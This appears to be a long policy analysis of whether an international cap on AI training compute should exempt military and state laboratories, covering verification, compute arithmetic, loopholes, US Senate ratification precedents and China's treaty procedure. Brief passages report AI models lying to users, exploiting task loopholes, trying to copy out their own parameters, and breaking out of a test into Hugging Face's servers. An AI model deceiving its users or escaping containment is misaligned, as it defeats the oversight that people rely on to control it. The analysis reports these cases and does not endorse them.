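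The worry about secrets is well founded, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. But this is a reason to limit what inspectors see, and a state granted such limits could still be fully bound by the cap. Arms controllers have sometimes found measurements that reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed.

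Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI has an equivalent, since no instrument can show in advance that a model will do harm. Compliance with a training cap is easier to check because it depends on how much computation the chips performed. Once tamper-resistant monitoring exists, inspectors could in principle measure that without learning what the model was for.

### Why the owner may not matter

The safety argument for limiting training starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, either through deliberate misuse or by acting against its developers' wishes. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce such a model, and nobody has a reliable way to control one. These concerns, if true, apply to a weapons laboratory's data centre as much as to a company's.

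The claim about catastrophe rests largely on expert judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This suggests the worry is common among specialists but doesn't prove it correct.

The evidence on control is more direct. Developers have caught models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, despite efforts to train them not to. They also can't fully explain why a model makes a particular choice. Scher and colleagues say that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either. They don't mention armies in that passage, but an army is unlikely to know more about this than the companies that supply its models.

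Barnett extends the argument to models that are not dangerous in themselves but could help develop a more dangerous successor or be modified into one. He holds that a government should be able to prevent these too. An army's model for writing software could fall into this class even if nobody at the laboratory thought of it as a weapon. Once it existed, other countries would have to worry about where it was running as well as what their rivals were training. Because a finished model needs only a few chips to run, they might have to monitor small clusters that the cap had left alone. An exemption could thus make the agreement more intrusive for everyone who wasn't exempt.

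Military ownership probably changes the risk somewhat. A single laboratory with no customers can take its time and doesn't have to release its model to the public. But it may connect the model to weapons or train it to attack computer networks, and secrecy would keep outside researchers from finding its faults. No public data show which effect is larger.

The safety case also weakens if the cap has a different purpose. If governments mainly want to stop companies from racing each other and releasing products before they are ready, a cap on commercial training would do that even if armies were exempt, provided that the companies couldn't keep racing through defence contracts. If the aim is to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, they would gain nothing from a model that stays on a classified network, though they might gain a great deal if it were stolen.

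Scher and colleagues list state abuses of power, such as AI-assisted surveillance and police-state oppression, among the risks that a halt could reduce. An exemption for intelligence agencies would leave the most capable models with the organisations best placed to use them for such abuses. Mass surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. For a government that supported the cap to prevent these abuses, exempting the state would be worse than exempting a company.

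### What a small exempt cluster could train

The caps in current proposals are low enough that a tiny share of the world's chips could exceed them. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count if the average chip is as fast as an H100. At 16-bit precision and 40% use:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

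The same sum gives the times for other clusters and caps.

| Exempt H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Under a 10^24 cap, an exempt laboratory with 100,000 chips could train a model in ten months with a thousand times the compute allowed to anyone else. That much compute would equal the highest cap in any of the proposals. Exempting fewer chips wouldn't help much, since 1,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in a month. A 10^25 cap has nearly the same problem. Any exempt cluster big enough to interest a major power would leave that power's training more or less unrestricted by either cap.

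Under a cap of 10^27, the effect of an exemption depends heavily on how many chips it covers. A laboratory with 10,000 exempt chips would take eight years to reach the cap, so in practice the exemption wouldn't let it do anything a company couldn't. With 100,000 chips it could exceed the cap, but only after most of a year. Solstice, a system planned for Argonne National Laboratory, will have 100,000 Blackwell chips, each roughly twice as fast as an H100, and could reach the cap in about five months. An exemption for national laboratories would cover Solstice even though Argonne works mainly on open science.

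These times are somewhat optimistic for the laboratory, because developers use a lot of computation on experiments before a large run, chips fail, and a military cluster may be busy answering users' questions. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, however, would halve the time needed to reach each limit, because the draft by Scher and colleagues counts every 8-bit operation in full.

Training methods also improve. The low end of current estimates is a threefold gain each year. At that rate, 100,000 exempt chips could do next year what takes 300,000 now, and the year after what takes 900,000. An agreement that fixed the number of exempt chips would therefore allow more training every year unless the exempt laboratories stopped improving their methods.

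### How companies could train inside the exemption

An exemption that began with a few military computers could soon cover much more, because companies would have good reasons to move their training into it. Most simply, a company that couldn't lawfully train its next model for the market could offer to train it under a defence contract for the Pentagon, which already has contracts with most of the leading American developers. The company would keep its team together and learn how to build the larger model, even if it couldn't sell the result. The Pentagon would keep access to the most advanced models, so neither side would have much interest in asking whether the model was truly military.

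Under an owner-based exemption, a company could also sell or lease a cluster to the government for the length of the run. The cap determines how inconvenient this would be. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a company with 100,000 chips could hand over the cluster for about three days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up the same chips for ten months, and the company would lose what other customers would have paid to use them.

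National laboratories offer a less deliberate way around the cap. Oak Ridge and Argonne already give outside scientists, including some from companies, time on their supercomputers. If the whole laboratory were exempt, a chemistry group could openly train a model above the cap for peaceful reasons, with commercial partners who would learn from the project. Over several years, a large amount of civilian research could move to exempt machines because larger models were legal there.

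People outside the exempt programme could also benefit from its models after training. A cap on training doesn't by itself forbid anyone to use a finished model, so a government could train a model for its army and later license it to hospitals or banks. Because contractors already have access to GenAI.mil, people outside the government might be using an exempt-trained model from its first day. A civilian developer could also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model could stay under the cap and still gain some of the exempt model's ability.

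Staffing problems and lost revenue would slow this migration. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens and would struggle to get security clearances. Others may not want the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, even though their employers were competing for the same business. Companies would also lose revenue from ordinary customers if the agreement actually kept exempt models off the market. A ban on releasing those models would probably protect the cap better than a rule about who may own the chips, but it would be hard to enforce against distillation.

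### How each side would react

Suppose the United States exempted 100,000 chips at a weapons laboratory and China could count them but not see what they were doing. The chips might spend the year running existing models, or they might complete one training run of 10^27 FLOP. Chinese planners would have to prepare for the second possibility. Hegseth's strategy would give them more reason to, since it says that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". China would probably ask for an exempt programme of at least the same size, and American planners would then make the same pessimistic assumptions about the Chinese chips.

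Fujimoto and Benz see a similar pattern in the nuclear arms race. The United States enlarged its arsenal to preserve an early lead, the Soviet Union caught up, and both kept adding more destructive weapons and more warheads per missile until they turned to arms control. The comparison is limited because governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. An exemption could make the two more alike by moving the largest training runs into government programmes.

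A rival that feared an exempt programme might also try to stop it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its members disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. An exempt programme would be lawful, so a rival couldn't use the treaty to justify sabotaging it, but the rival would have just as much reason to fear what the programme might produce.

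An exemption might also help sustain the agreement. A government that can train lawfully has less reason to hide chips or leave, and its rival may find a declared programme easier to watch than a secret one. If the alternative is no agreement, an exemption might at least get each side to declare how much military computing it has. This benefit depends on each side believing the other's declaration. Barnett argues that states will accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, and they have little basis for that confidence if inspectors can't enter exempt sites.

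A cap that exempts the military would slow either government only if its exempt programme advanced more slowly than its companies would have without the cap. The Pentagon's record suggests that a US military programme might do so, at least at first, if it had to rely on its own staff. But the Pentagon could afford to catch up. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3 billion before buildings and electricity, well under 1% of the annual US defence budget. It could also hire researchers whose work the cap had made illegal elsewhere.

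The delay would therefore depend mostly on keeping companies out of the exempt programme and keeping the programme's models away from those companies' customers. The number of exempt chips would also have to stay small compared with the cap, and each government would need a way to verify all of this in the other country. With a 10^27 cap and 10,000 exempt chips on each side, the arrangement could slow both countries considerably. With a 10^24 cap, it would fail even if both sides kept every promise, because the exempt chips could pass the limit within days.

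The Pentagon spent much of 2026 spreading its work among more companies, so it would be unlikely to accept terms that excluded them from exempt programmes. American inspectors would also struggle to tell whether engineers at a Chinese military site worked for the state or for a nominally private company. If companies could train for the exempt programmes, the cap would still restrain firms without defence customers and countries without exempt laboratories, but the two governments with the most computing power could continue much as before.

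## Ratification in Washington

Someone who accepts that a military exemption would badly weaken a training cap might still offer one, believing that the United States would never join without it. The Senate's record on four earlier agreements only partly supports this argument. Senators obtained money for related programmes and limits on inspection much more often than they freed the armed forces from a treaty's main rule. But the record leaves out agreements that presidents never submitted because the Pentagon opposed them so strongly.

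### The routes to approval

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 take part. The House of Representatives has no vote. After the Senate consents, the President decides whether to ratify the treaty.

Both houses can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which takes a simple majority in each. But opponents in the Senate can usually prolong debate until three-fifths of all senators vote to end it, according to Yeas & Nays' *Senate roll call 293* (2026), so in practice the agreement would need 60 senators instead of 67. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Congress approved it with an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, in which it asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.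 In a similar amendment to an AI agreement, Congress might ask for at least as many exempt chips as China had.

A president can also make an executive agreement without Congress, but not on every subject. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the government may commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only by treaty or with further legislation. In its resolutions on the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, the Senate declared that it intends to consider such limits only as treaties.

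An exemption could help a president who wanted to avoid Congress. A cap on the Pentagon's computers might count as a limit on armaments, although no court has decided whether a supercomputer is an armament. A cap that left out the armed forces probably wouldn't count. But the president would still need a statute to punish companies that trained above the cap on their own chips. A president acting alone could much more easily order federal agencies to stay under the cap, but an exemption would release those agencies from it.

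### Where an exemption could enter

If negotiators put an exemption in the text, every other government sees it before signing and can ask for the same. The Senate can also add one when it gives its consent. A reservation changes the United States' obligations to the other parties, so they may object, and in an agreement between only the United States and China, China would have to accept it. A condition usually governs domestic action, and might require the President to certify something before ratifying or to run inspections in a certain way.

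Congress could also weaken the cap through the law that implements it. It might exclude federal agencies from the definition of a "person" who must obey the cap, or let the President turn inspectors away, as it did in 1998 for chemical weapons. Foreign governments have no vote on that law, but the United States would still be fully bound by the treaty. The House would also have to approve the law, and could refuse to pass one at all.

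### What senators obtained

The table sets out the Senate's decisions on four agreements and what supporters offered or senators secured in each case.

| Agreement | Senate decision | Freedom from the main rule | Limits on inspection | Money and programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Approved 74–26, April 24, 1997 | Some military uses of tear gas | No samples sent abroad; warrants for unwilling sites | Better chemical and biological defences; a ceiling on US contributions |
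| Comprehensive Test Ban | Rejected 48–51, with one senator voting "present", October 13, 1999 | None | Only those in the treaty | About $4.5 billion a year to maintain warheads without testing |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Approved without a roll call, March 31, 2004 | The US arsenal was never covered | National-security exclusion in the text | None of note |
| New START | Approved 71–26, December 22, 2010 | None | Only those in the treaty | About $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex |

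The Senate approved the CWC with 28 conditions, most of which the convention's supporters had negotiated with Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and its leading opponent. One condition came close to a military exemption. The convention bans tear gas and similar agents "as a method of warfare", but the Senate required the President to certify that American forces could still use them against combatants in certain peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party. The condition also told the President not to change a 1975 executive order that permits some defensive uses of these agents in war.

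That condition covered a minor weapon, and the ban on nerve agents and mustard gas applied to the armed forces in full. The Pentagon was giving up little, since Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the old stockpile be destroyed. Senators cared more about inspections. They required certification that samples collected in the United States would not go to foreign laboratories, and search warrants where a site's owner refused entry. They voted down five other conditions, including one that would have delayed ratification until Russia ratified. Congress did not give the President the power to refuse an inspection until the implementing act, eighteen months after the vote.

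### The laboratories and the test ban

The test-ban treaty is the best evidence for the view that the Senate insists on military freedom. In 1995 the Pentagon wanted to keep the right to conduct small tests, with yields of up to 500 tons, but President Bill Clinton decided on a complete ban. To reassure the armed forces and the weapons laboratories, he promised six safeguards, including a well-funded programme to maintain warheads using experiments and computer simulation. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a weapon essential to the deterrent.

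The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee six days before the vote. They considered the existing weapons safe and reliable, but they couldn't guarantee that the new programme would keep them so without tests. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the most sceptical of the three, warned that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it observed a strict zero-yield limit while other countries tested just below the size that monitors could detect. The same argument would apply to a low training cap, which a rival could break with a small hidden cluster.

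It is hard to tell how many votes the laboratories changed. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, and only four Republicans supported it. Republican leaders had scheduled the vote with about two weeks' notice, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it. An exemption for small tests might have satisfied the laboratories without saving the treaty, because many opponents thought other countries could cheat undetected, and allowing small tests would have made cheating harder to detect.

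If senators considered a training cap, they would probably ask the directors of the same laboratories whether they could maintain the arsenal under it. The directors would have a weaker objection than in 1999, because the cap would not cover warhead simulations, which do not involve training an AI model. They might object more strongly to inspectors who wanted to see what El Capitan was being used for. They could also argue that future work on warheads will depend on AI models too large for the cap, a claim that a senator without clearance for the details would find difficult to judge.

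### An exclusion and a spending promise

The IAEA Additional Protocol had the broadest exemption of the four agreements, and American negotiators had written it into the text before the Senate saw it. Senators added conditions requiring the President to certify, before ratifying, that the government would have rules in place for using the exemption and managed access, and would have assessed the risks of inspection at the sites it planned to declare. The Senate then consented without a roll call.

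The protocol required almost nothing of the American armed forces to begin with, so its ratification is weak evidence that exemptions work. Even so, the process took more than ten years. The United States signed in 1998, the President sent the text to the Senate in 2002, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009. An exclusion may have removed the main objection without giving anyone much reason to hurry.

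New START cut the number of deployed American and Russian nuclear warheads to 1,550 each. Senators obtained statements that the treaty put almost no restrictions on missile defence, but no extra warheads for the armed forces. Under pressure from Senator Jon Kyl and other Republicans, the Obama administration also raised its planned spending on the weapons complex to about $85 billion over ten years. As a condition of its consent, the Senate required the President to submit a report if Congress later provided less money than the plan called for.

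The money changed the laboratories' position. In December 2010 their three directors wrote to the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee that they were pleased with the revised budget and thought it adequate to sustain the arsenal under the treaty's limits. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, including both senators from Tennessee, where the government makes uranium parts for warheads. Kyl still voted against it. For 2012, Congress gave the weapons programme about $400 million less than President Barack Obama had requested. A senator who remembered that shortfall might trust a written exemption more than a promise of money.

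### The agreements that never arrived

These four cases don't show that ratification requires a military exemption. The Senate approved New START without one and the CWC with a very small one. A generous programme doesn't guarantee success either. The test-ban treaty failed even though it had both money and the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers.

The record leaves out agreements that failed before reaching the Senate. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, mainly to keep mines in Korea. Other governments refused, and Clinton didn't sign, so the Senate never voted on it. The Pentagon may have more influence at this stage than it has over senators, because a president is unlikely to send them a treaty that military leaders say they cannot accept.

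A training cap might also require the armed forces to give up more than either arms treaty that passed did, because they want more capable AI models every year. Congress could partly compensate them by funding lawful AI work, such as chips to run existing models, smaller specialised systems, and better defences against a rival's AI. The Senate's defence spending bill for 2027 provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, so Congress could afford a very large programme. Whether this would satisfy the Pentagon would depend largely on whether China were under the same limit.

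### Who would ask for one

The Energy Department's laboratories have the most direct interest in training. In November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the department is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools on a single platform. Its laboratories are to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. Some of these models might be small enough to stay below all of the proposed caps. But the order lists national security among the mission's aims, so the department could seek an exemption for the whole platform, including its civilian work.

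The Pentagon mostly uses models that companies have trained, as its GenAI.mil platform shows. In its January strategy, it promised to put the latest commercial models into service quickly, so it has an interest in protecting its suppliers' training as well as its own. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access to commercial computing during a national emergency. If it did, an exemption for reserved chips could suddenly cover more of them in a crisis, when a rival would be most worried about it.

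The same plan called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The agencies would probably care more about keeping inspectors out than about the size of their training runs, because a log of their chips' activity could reveal which signals or languages they were studying. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence heads the President's new AI task force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The official responsible for the agencies most likely to want secrecy would therefore have a leading part in deciding whether to seek an exemption.

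Contractors have mixed interests. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, and under a cap all four would gain from an exemption that covered this work. However, Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have disagreed with Trump over his resistance to more government oversight. They might support a cap that bound all their competitors, but would have less reason to do so if it let a competitor with a better defence contract continue training.

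In Congress, the Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, but the armed services committees write defence policy and can call the laboratory directors to testify. In its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

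### Bills to restrain military AI

That draft, which the committee finished on June 10, also contains the most important restraints on military AI now before Congress. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is already Pentagon policy, and explain what that means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record system failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

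Most of this text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers his provision on human authority over lethal force. The committee left out some stricter ideas. The Arms Control Association notes that the text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, and that it does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

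Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in her Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. She introduced it on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, with no later action on record. The bill would require a very senior official to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI in writing, after tests and a legal review. These uses include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own networks. The Pentagon would normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of such systems. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, it could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment.

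The secretary of defense would decide whether the circumstances were extraordinary, much as a government does under a self-judging clause. But the department would still have to tell Congress and explain the delay.

Gillibrand's bill comes closer to covering training in its rules for contractors. Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have to report the theft of a model's parameters, or a model's attempt to copy them out, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have seven days to report worrying behaviour they had not already disclosed. The U.S. Senate text gives deception, unauthorised autonomous action and automated research towards more powerful AI as examples. These reports could help Congress watch an exempt programme, because they would cover models still in training. But the duty falls on contractors and the bill protects classified information, so neither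 the public nor a foreign government would learn much from the reports.

None of these provisions limits how much computation the Pentagon may use to train a model. Gillibrand's proposal would let the secretary consider scale when deciding which models count as frontier models, but it would only create a duty to report. Members of Congress have mainly objected to what the armed forces might do with AI, and a senator could vote for every one of these restraints and still support exempting the military from a cap on training computation.

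Disputes that have little to do with AI have delayed even these modest rules. Senate Democrats blocked the defence authorization bill in July because they opposed the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). By December 3, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, thought the bill could pass as part of a larger package. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that congressional leaders hoped to combine it with a measure to keep the government open after December 11. They had not yet settled the package, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped. Gillibrand's separate bill will lapse when the current Congress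 ends in early January, unless Congress acts on it first.

### The President and the next Senate

The Trump administration does not want a cap. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day, Vance said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump also rejected global regulation.

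Trump also signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This would complicate the drafting of any agreement to prevent superintelligence, since the American government would use nearly the same term for ordinary AI systems, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions. A limit stated in FLOP would avoid the problem.

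The administration may not have fully settled its policy. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If one faction came to favour limits on companies, an exemption for the armed forces and intelligence agencies might help it win over the others. There is currently no treaty that could include such an exemption, and only the President can submit a treaty to the Senate.

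The Senate will change sooner than the presidency. On December 3 it had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents. From January, Democrats will have a 56–44 majority, counting the two independents who sit with them (Deccan Chronicle's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026)). They gained nine seats, the most in almost 70 years (Newsday's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026)). They will also control the House.

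If all 56 supported a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans to reach two-thirds. Supporters of New START started with a similar number, 58, and won over 13 Republicans, but supporters of the test ban won over only four. To approve an agreement by ordinary law, the same 56 would need four Republicans to end debate. They would also need the President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so the lower threshold would help little if the President opposed the agreement.

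Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. So if Trump or a later president signed a cap, its supporters could wait until they had more votes, although American companies and agencies might keep training in the meantime.

Some Republicans are open to limits on AI. Before introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Bernie Sanders attended a conference on the subject with Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Fortune reports that the issue has disrupted the usual political alliances. But Republicans who distrust AI companies may still trust the armed forces, so the 11 votes might be easier to win for a cap that binds companies and exempts the Pentagon, particularly if China's military programme stayed closed to inspectors.

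## Approval in Beijing

The Communist Party's leadership settles the terms of China's treaties before anyone signs them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies treaties, has never rejected one, as far as public records show. China's leaders would therefore not need a military exemption to secure ratification, and if China asks for one, it will be because they want it.

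### How China concludes a treaty

The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) sets out the procedure. The Foreign Ministry, often with another department, writes a Chinese draft of the treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve the draft, and must approve it again if the talks lead to major changes. After the treaty is signed, the State Council reviews the text again and sends it to the Standing Committee, a group of about 170 legislators who act for the full congress between its yearly sessions. If they approve it, the president ratifies the treaty. China follows much the same steps to amend or leave a treaty.

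Unlike the US Senate, the Standing Committee is not an independent check. Under rules issued by the National People's Congress (2022), it must "uphold the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The Party also decides earlier in the process, since officials must report any treaty that involves vital national interests, including security, to its Central Committee before concluding it (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) makes a central leading body responsible for the "top-level design" of foreign policy. That body is a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping.

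The same 2022 regulations require government lawyers to check a treaty against Chinese law before signature. Inspections of military data centres would almost certainly conflict with China's secrecy laws, so officials would have to address the conflict during negotiations. In the United States, Congress gave the president the power to refuse CWC inspections after the Senate had approved the convention. China's negotiators would be more likely to ask for such a power in the treaty itself, where other governments could bargain over it.

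The armed forces have no formal role in this procedure. They answer to the Central Military Commission, which the State Council doesn't control and the 1990 law doesn't mention. Outsiders can only infer how the commission takes part in arms-control decisions. Xi leads both the commission and the Party, so he would presumably settle any dispute between diplomats and generals. The generals may be in a poor position to resist him. By late January 2026, Xi and one general were the only members of the commission who had not been purged or placed under investigation. That might make it easier for Xi to limit military computing if he wants to.

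Under the 2022 regulations, a treaty on defence applies to Hong Kong and Macao once Beijing notifies their governments, whereas Beijing normally asks for their comments first on other multilateral treaties (China Justice Observer, *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties*, 2022). This could affect a training cap directly, because Hong Kong is a trading hub through which restricted chips have reached the mainland, and other states would want the cap to apply there from the start.

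Foreign governments would learn little about China's position until its negotiators presented it. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the Chinese statement on the planned military crisis memorandum was one page long, and ABC News called it "light on details". Chinese negotiators can cite the Party leadership when asking for a concession, much as an American president can cite reluctant senators, but outsiders cannot tell how much support a proposal has among Party leaders.

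### What China has opened to inspectors

China's record on chemical weapons is the best evidence that it would accept inspections. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. The government doesn't break down the other 193, though some must have concerned the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War.

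These figures show that China can accept a large, routine inspection system at sites it has declared. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to inspection of a secret military site, since nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. China also has reason to distrust inspections prompted by a rival's accusation. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and the searchers found none.

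China bargained over an exemption in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, but dropped the demand in June 1996 in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the question. It also wanted inspections to be harder to start, and the negotiators agreed that an inspection would need 30 of the 51 votes in the treaty's executive council. China then signed a text that would let foreign inspectors into the area around a suspected test, even on a military range.

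China has not ratified the test ban treaty in the 30 years since signing it. The white paper doesn't mention this. It lists the treaty among those China "has joined" and refers to "domestic preparatory work" for carrying it out. Outside analysts usually infer that Beijing is waiting for the United States, which hasn't ratified it either. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a small secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. Because the treaty isn't in force, neither side can use its inspections to settle the matter.

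China's Additional Protocol with the IAEA reveals even less about its military sites. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force. But its version mainly requires China to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that don't have nuclear weapons, which helps the agency look for secret programmes in those countries. It gives inspectors no general right to search for undeclared activity in China. The American version needed a national-security exclusion because it started from the full standard text, while China's version covered so little of China's territory that an exclusion would have had almost no effect.

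China has refused numerical limits on warheads like those Washington and Moscow used to have. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its senior arms-control official, said China would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he didn't expect this to happen. In the white paper, China still holds that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first and that the others should join "when conditions are ripe". It also holds that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most for now.

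A training cap needs transparency about capabilities, because a rival can't learn from a statement of intentions how many chips a base holds. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?*, thinks that more detail on China's nuclear arsenal "was never likely". Analysts often attribute the secrecy to the arsenal's size, since a smaller force depends more on an enemy not knowing where it is or how much of it would survive an attack. China also has far fewer AI chips than the United States. If its planners think about chips as they seem to think about warheads, they might object more to a register of military computers than to the cap.

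China supports verification in some arms-control agreements. It wants a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" for the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. But the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014 has no verification system. Like most large powers, China seems more willing to support inspection when its rival has more to lose from it.

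### What officials have said about military AI

In the white paper's section on military AI, the government calls for human control of weapons, respect for international humanitarian law and a "prudent and responsible" approach by major countries. It promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and says in the same paragraph that China will go on developing military AI according to its own defence needs. Nothing in the section would limit the size of a training run or let inspectors see one.

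China drew a similar distinction in 2018, at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A training cap limits development, so this is a more relevant precedent than China's many statements about human control. But the position is eight years old and concerned a narrow class of weapons.

China has grown less willing to sign the non-binding statements at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which a group of countries, mostly US allies, organises outside the UN. It endorsed a general "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, it attended but didn't endorse a more detailed "blueprint". In February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña, Spain.

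China's objection may be partly to the forum. An early version of the Seoul text called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed to that principle with President Joe Biden two months after the summit. The white paper opposes rules written by "certain country blocs" and calls for the UN to take the lead. A cap drafted by American allies would therefore start at a disadvantage in Beijing, however it treated armed forces.

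Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have become much stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of these risks.

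If Chinese leaders believe this, they have the same reason as anyone else to include armies in a cap. But Qing doesn't propose such a cap. He lists control of military AI among the areas where falling trust between major powers has made cooperation difficult, and blames unnamed countries for export controls and small exclusive clubs. He recommends building trust through less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. In that sequence, inspections of military computers would come near the end. The essay is a good guide to what the Party is willing to print, but it isn't a negotiating position.

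An earlier comment on the journal's website discussed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The comment, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (2026), attributes the breach to America's market-led approach and its low attention to safety. Chinese officials who share this view might welcome a cap on American companies but be slower to accept that their own military laboratories need one.

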